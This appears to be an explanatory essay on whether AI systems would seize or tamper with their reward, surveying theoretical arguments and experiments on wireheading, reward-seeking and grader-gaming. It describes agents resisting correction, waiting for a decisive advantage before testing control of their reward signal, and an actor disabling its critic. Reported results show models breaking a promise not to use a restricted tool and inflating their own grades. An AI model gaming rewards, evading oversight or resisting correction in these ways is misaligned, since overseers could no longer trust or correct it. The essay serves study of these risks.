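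The second agent does not wirehead, but it resists correction because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which is bad by its current standard. The third agent plans as if it would go on using the current function forever, so it has no reason to protect that function, change it or seek a correction. The fourth agent does have a reason to seek correction, though Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager for information about people's wishes might interrogate them by force.

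These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores states of the world, not reward functions. The result for the second agent also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues describe how these assumptions could fail. For example, if others could inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

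For Bostrom's example, the most important requirement is that the function score states of the world. Judging plans by the current function prevents an agent from gaining by changing that function. But if the function gave a high score to a high number in the reward register, the agent would still favour seizing the register.

False information is a separate problem. In another version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares and can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens. It gets the highest reward by covering its view with them and walking to the goal area. Judging by the current reward function doesn't help, because the function scores the camera image and counts the fakes as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining this method with Hibbard's approach, so that the function scores the agent's beliefs about the diamonds instead. The agent might then look for beliefs that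 the function scores incorrectly.

They prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences. For the same reason, reward tokens may not work.

### Can a learner tell what reward means?

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that has to learn its goal from reward faces an ambiguity. If people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, the agent may infer that its goal is to satisfy them or to have the reward sent. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the agent leaves the signal alone. If it interferes with the signal and receives a large reward, that result supports the second hypothesis, which no observation can refute.

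In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that the paper's argument for catastrophe uses six assumptions. In plain terms, they are:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that people intended over the goal of having the reward sent.
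4. Testing which goal is correct costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The third looks weakest, because designers might supply such a bias. The earlier invented example shows how strong it would have to be. Honest work brings 0.6 per step, the maximum is 1, and γ is 0.99, so honest work is worth 60. Let p be the agent's probability that only the sending matters. It can seize the signal for one step to find out. If only the sending matters, it keeps control and gets 100. Otherwise it gets nothing for that step and goes back to work, for a total of 59.4. The test is worthwhile if

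100p + 59.4(1 − p) > 60

which is true for any p above about 1.5%. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.9999, would run the test if p were above about 0.015%. To deter it, the bias towards the intended goal would have to exceed 6,600 to one.

The fourth assumption fails if people are watching closely. With γ = 0.99 and p = 10%, the test is worth about 63.5, so a 6% chance that it leads to permanent shutdown is enough to deter the agent. But this protection disappears once the agent has a decisive strategic advantage, and the agent could wait until then. Protection against Bostrom's AI therefore has to depend on the third assumption.

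A learning system might have a reason to seize its reward because such systems often favour simple hypotheses, and "the number in this register is high" may be a much simpler hypothesis about its goal than "people are satisfied with the world".

Some designs avoid the ambiguity. Hibbard's agent takes its goal from a specification rather than inferring it from reward, so the argument does not apply to it. Everitt and Hutter's restriction would probably block the test. Suppose their chess program gives equal probability to "winning is good" and "a sensor reading of 1 is good". It has lost a game and could rewire the sensor to read 1. B gives a reward of 1 after rewiring a probability of one, while C gives it only one half. Because B and C differ, the program may not rewire the sensor, so it never runs the experiment that would favour tampering. This protection requires B and C to match almost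 exactly everywhere else, which a large learned system may not achieve.

Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about several other remedies. One is to make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about the near future. In the example, an agent with γ = 0 would tamper only if p were above 60%, since it could not benefit later from what it learned. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers people's goals from their behaviour. Everitt and Hutter think its simplest versions are still vulnerable, because the agent may alter its own sensory input until the evidence points to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

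### Wireheading inside an agent

Even an agent with a goal about the world might wirehead if one of its parts pursued a goal of its own. Armstrong, in *Superintelligence and wireheading*, imagines an AI in which one module suggests plans, another predicts their results, a third rates those results, and a fourth chooses the plan with the highest rating. If the choosing module became very good at predicting ratings, it might start choosing plans that lead the rating module to give inflated ratings later, or plans that rewire the rating module. The choosing module would then have a reason to protect the rewired module, much as Bostrom's AI protects its signal.

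A commenter on the post asked why the choosing module would care about future ratings. Its job is to pick the best plan available now, and if it does only that, it gains nothing from inflated scores later. The commenter also doubted that the other modules would try to acquire resources, since any plan to do so would have to go through the rating module. These objections are strong against the AI that Armstrong describes, because nothing in it gives the choosing module a goal that extends over time.

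They are weaker against a common design called actor–critic, which Bostrom discusses in chapter 12. One part, the actor, selects actions to minimize the disapproval of another part, the critic. If the actor plans ahead to reduce future disapproval, it has the long-term goal that Armstrong's module lacks, and could achieve it by altering or removing the critic. Bostrom compares such an actor to a dictator who dissolves parliament. In a limited system, designers can prevent this tampering by giving the actor no way to change the critic. A sufficiently capable actor might find a way anyway, because the critic is a physical process on a computer.

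## Do systems trained by reinforcement learning come to want reward?

Developers train a neural network by rewarding its behaviour rather than writing a goal into it, so its goals are whatever the training produces. Bostrom stipulates that the system in his example has reward as its final goal. The example therefore applies to trained systems only if training tends to make them value reward for its own sake.

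Bostrom expects that systems trained by reinforcement learning will usually come to want reward. He writes that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, quotes this in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) and calls it "nonsense". They disagree about what a reward does inside a network.

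### Turner's argument

Turner had given his reasons in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a later note he limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly, without building a model of the world. The network gives each action a in situation s a probability π(a | s). After an action, the simplest of these methods changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = αA ∇log π(a | s)

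where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, α is a small step size, and A is how much more reward followed than expected. Reward affects the network only through A, which sets how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network may never receive the number as an input.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The argument then runs as follows:

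1. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the robot's action.
2. Those computations were mostly about trash, such as recognizing it and picking it up.
3. The robot therefore becomes more inclined to put trash away.
4. Later it learns what the button does. It can foresee that pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press buttons.
5. A robot that cares about trash has no reason to want that change, so it doesn't press the button for the sake of reward.

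Reward can still become a goal on this account if the system thinks about reward before receiving it. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about the reward. Turner expects intelligent agents to have a weak desire for reward but not to make it their main goal.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly want to spread their genes. Training also favours seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

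Theorems also show that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but these theorems assume the learner explores enough to discover every source of reward. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world.

Step 5 doesn't rule out the AI seizing the button. In a footnote, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. It would then go back to putting away trash instead of guarding its reward number forever, but people would lose control of the button either way. Turner's argument is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's account of why the AI would seize the button than against the claim that it would.

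### Agents that plan

Steven Byrnes had already made a similar argument, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, about agents that do build a model of the world. Such an agent learns to predict how much reward different situations will bring. Bostrom treats these predictions as merely a means to reward, but Byrnes regards them as the agent's desires, because the agent uses them to choose its plans.

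Training revises these desires when a prediction is wrong. If the agent expects reward r̂ and receives r, the error is

δ = r − r̂

and the learning algorithm assigns it to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Suppose a child who expects nothing from candy eats some and gets a reward of 1. The error is 1, and candy becomes desirable. Once the child expects a reward of 1, the error is zero and learning stops. If the child later finds out that certain brain signals always accompany the reward, that knowledge alone creates no desire for the signals. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Timing may also work against wireheading, because credit may go mainly to things that come just before the reward.

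Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which makes an agent prefer more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong one, which leaves it caring about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind. Bostrom's AI has the strong kind. Byrnes thinks a robot with a reward button might or might not want to grab the button.

"Finders keepers" protects the first desire only while that desire keeps predicting reward correctly. If candy sometimes brought no reward, the prediction errors would return, and a concept that predicted reward better could replace candy as the object of desire. The same applies to an AI whose grader makes mistakes.

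### Would wanting reward score better?

In reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by simply trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the pursuit of reward over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this depends on how often the actions that earn the most reward differ from those that complete the task.

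Suppose, for illustration, that a grader wrongly rejects good work on 5% of tasks. A model that always does good work scores 0.95, while one that works out what the grader will accept scores 1. The second model's higher score gives it an advantage in training, which disappears if the grader never makes mistakes. Byrnes replied that a small advantage may not determine which policy the model learns. Other features of training may favour a different policy, and an agent that already likes completing the task may avoid the actions that would teach it to like reward.

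Christiano's case is stronger for today's language models than for Turner's robot. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and reward, so thoughts about a grader can precede even its first rewards. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this situation. He also acknowledged that training on many different tasks might favour reward-based thinking, because it could help with both mazes and sonnets, unlike a skill specific to mazes.

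Other critics argue that Turner's description doesn't fit all reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves before choosing one. With enough computing time, the search would reach the end of every possible game and use the true rewards. Turner replied that in practice most of AlphaZero's strength comes from a learned estimate of how good each position is, not from searching on reward directly.

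Even if the commenter is right, AlphaZero can't wirehead, because its search covers only moves on the board and can't consider changing the memory that records who won. An AI that ran a similar search over a model of the real world, including its own computer, would be much closer to Bostrom's example. Another critic argued that Bostrom had exactly such a system in mind, one that keeps learning while it acts and pursues long-term consequences.

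A simple training method might also produce a network that pursues reward by a more sophisticated method of its own. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If it has no memory, it learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further training. This second network uses reward to choose its actions, but it wouldn't necessarily value a forged reward, since it has only used reward to find the better lever.

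Bostrom's example has also come up in a dispute about whether his book is out of date. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that *Superintelligence* mostly assumed people would program an AI's values by hand. A reader replied by quoting Bostrom's sentence about an AI that seizes the reward mechanism. The quotation shows that Bostrom considered AIs trained by reward. But it only partly answers the critic, because training in that example improves the AI's methods and never changes its final goal, which Bostrom assumes from the start.

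### Reward-seekers and fitness-seekers

Even if training produces an AI that wants reward, the AI may want it over a much shorter period than the AI Bostrom imagines. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Such an AI would use any bug it found that let it overwrite that reward. But it would have no reason to protect that reward after the episode ended, so the argument for unlimited expansion would not apply to it.

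An episode may be too short for a takeover. If the AI gets its reward after writing one piece of software, it probably can't disempower humanity before then. The danger is greater if it believes that its whole period of use is one long episode.

Mallen argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers also apply to a wider family, which he calls fitness-seekers. These AIs want whatever leads training and selection to preserve their way of thinking, or something closely connected with it. For example, one might care only about the return on its present action (the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it). If this AI is a language model that gets a single reward at the end of an episode, it behaves just like an ordinary reward-seeker. It might still be safer, because taking over with one action is close to impossible, though Mallen thinks it might manage to cooperate with itself across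 actions.

Another fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system that people end up using and will give up reward to achieve this. Mallen proposes an "honest test" to distinguish it from a reward-seeker. Developers offer the AI full control of its own training on an isolated computer and truthfully explain the situation. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then reject it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. If developers train against the AIs that fail, they may end up with influence-seekers or with reward-seekers that no longer trust the test.

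Mallen doesn't expect real systems to fit these descriptions neatly. An AI that mostly wants immediate reward might also care slightly about the distant future. That concern could become dominant as the AI reflected on its goals, because an AI that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire. An AI could develop the long time horizon Bostrom describes in this way, but the argument is speculative.

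### Testing what models believe about their graders

A model's high score doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's judgement behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Apollo, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a way to test whether a model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

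A model may suspect that a claim in its prompt is a trick, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. They wrote fictional news articles, textbooks and academic papers in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

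grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers for-loops)

For example, if the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, but it stayed comparatively flat when the documents instead set the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to every authority it read about.

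The next experiment tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version, these preferences were reversed.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
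|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A test that encouraged this belief would have made the later model look better behaved, even though its honesty depended far more on the grader than the earlier model's did.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed tests. The average grader gap was 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. They also trained models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified which authority a model had been trained to favour, though the gaps were smaller for the model that favoured the user.

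Of the three experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a motive to obtain reward, because changing the model's belief about reward changed what it did. The result is hard to reconcile with Turner's 2024 statement that nobody had ever trained a system that intentionally sought to maximize reward, although acting on a grader's preferences is weaker than maximizing reward. The result doesn't show that reward was the model's final goal, because the definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to avoid modification. The experiment also gave the model no chance to take control of the grader, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would try.

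According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness is weaker evidence of wanting reward than a change in behaviour, since a model can be aware of a grader without trying to score well. Suppressing this awareness in a later model mostly affected superficial habits of style and presentation.

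### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward in one of three conditions. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. In the first condition, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In the second, the models also graded themselves, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade of itself was its reward.

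A short proof shows that choosing the top grade is the best strategy in that last condition. If the top grade always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r, choosing the top grade is better by at least 1 − r. Training led the models towards this strategy. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do the task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

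Reward did not cause all of the inflation. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55, more than half as much, when they did not.

The models in this experiment controlled their reward channel, but the researchers gave them that control, so they did not have to discover the channel or break into it. Their behaviour also fits Turner's account well. A high grade produced a high reward, and the simple policy-gradient training then made high grades more likely. This process does not require the model to know that the grade is a reward, and Africa and Ting did not test whether it knew. The experiment is therefore evidence of a behaviour that training reinforced, not of a motive. Africa and Ting also warn that larger models might behave differently.

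Other experiments have gone beyond supplying such a channel. According to the survey of earlier work in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. This is closer to the seizure of reward that Bostrom describes, though tampering alone does not show what a model wants.

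### Agents with a limited need

The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* also had control by design, since one of their seven actions reset their needs to zero. Each agent had three needs, which began at 0.5 and grew over time. Its drive was the sum of the squares of those needs. It received a reward equal to any fall in the drive, so its total reward could not exceed the initial drive of 0.75.

Agents solved a task involving a key and a locked door in 2 of 80 training runs when the reset action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it was not. They solved a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it. On the first task, the trained agents earned a total reward of about 0.7 per episode, while the best routes that solved it earned at least 1.46 on every layout checked, so the agents were not maximizing reward.

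These agents hardly developed a habit of pressing the reset. Choosing at random among the seven actions, they would have pressed it on about 14% of steps. They pressed it on only 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. Their choices overall remained close to random. They had mostly failed to learn the task, so it is misleading to describe them as preferring easy reward to hard work. One explanation, suggested but not tested in the study, is that an agent acting almost at random already presses the reset often enough to collect nearly all of the limited reward. These frequent small rewards may then obscure the rare one for reaching the goal.
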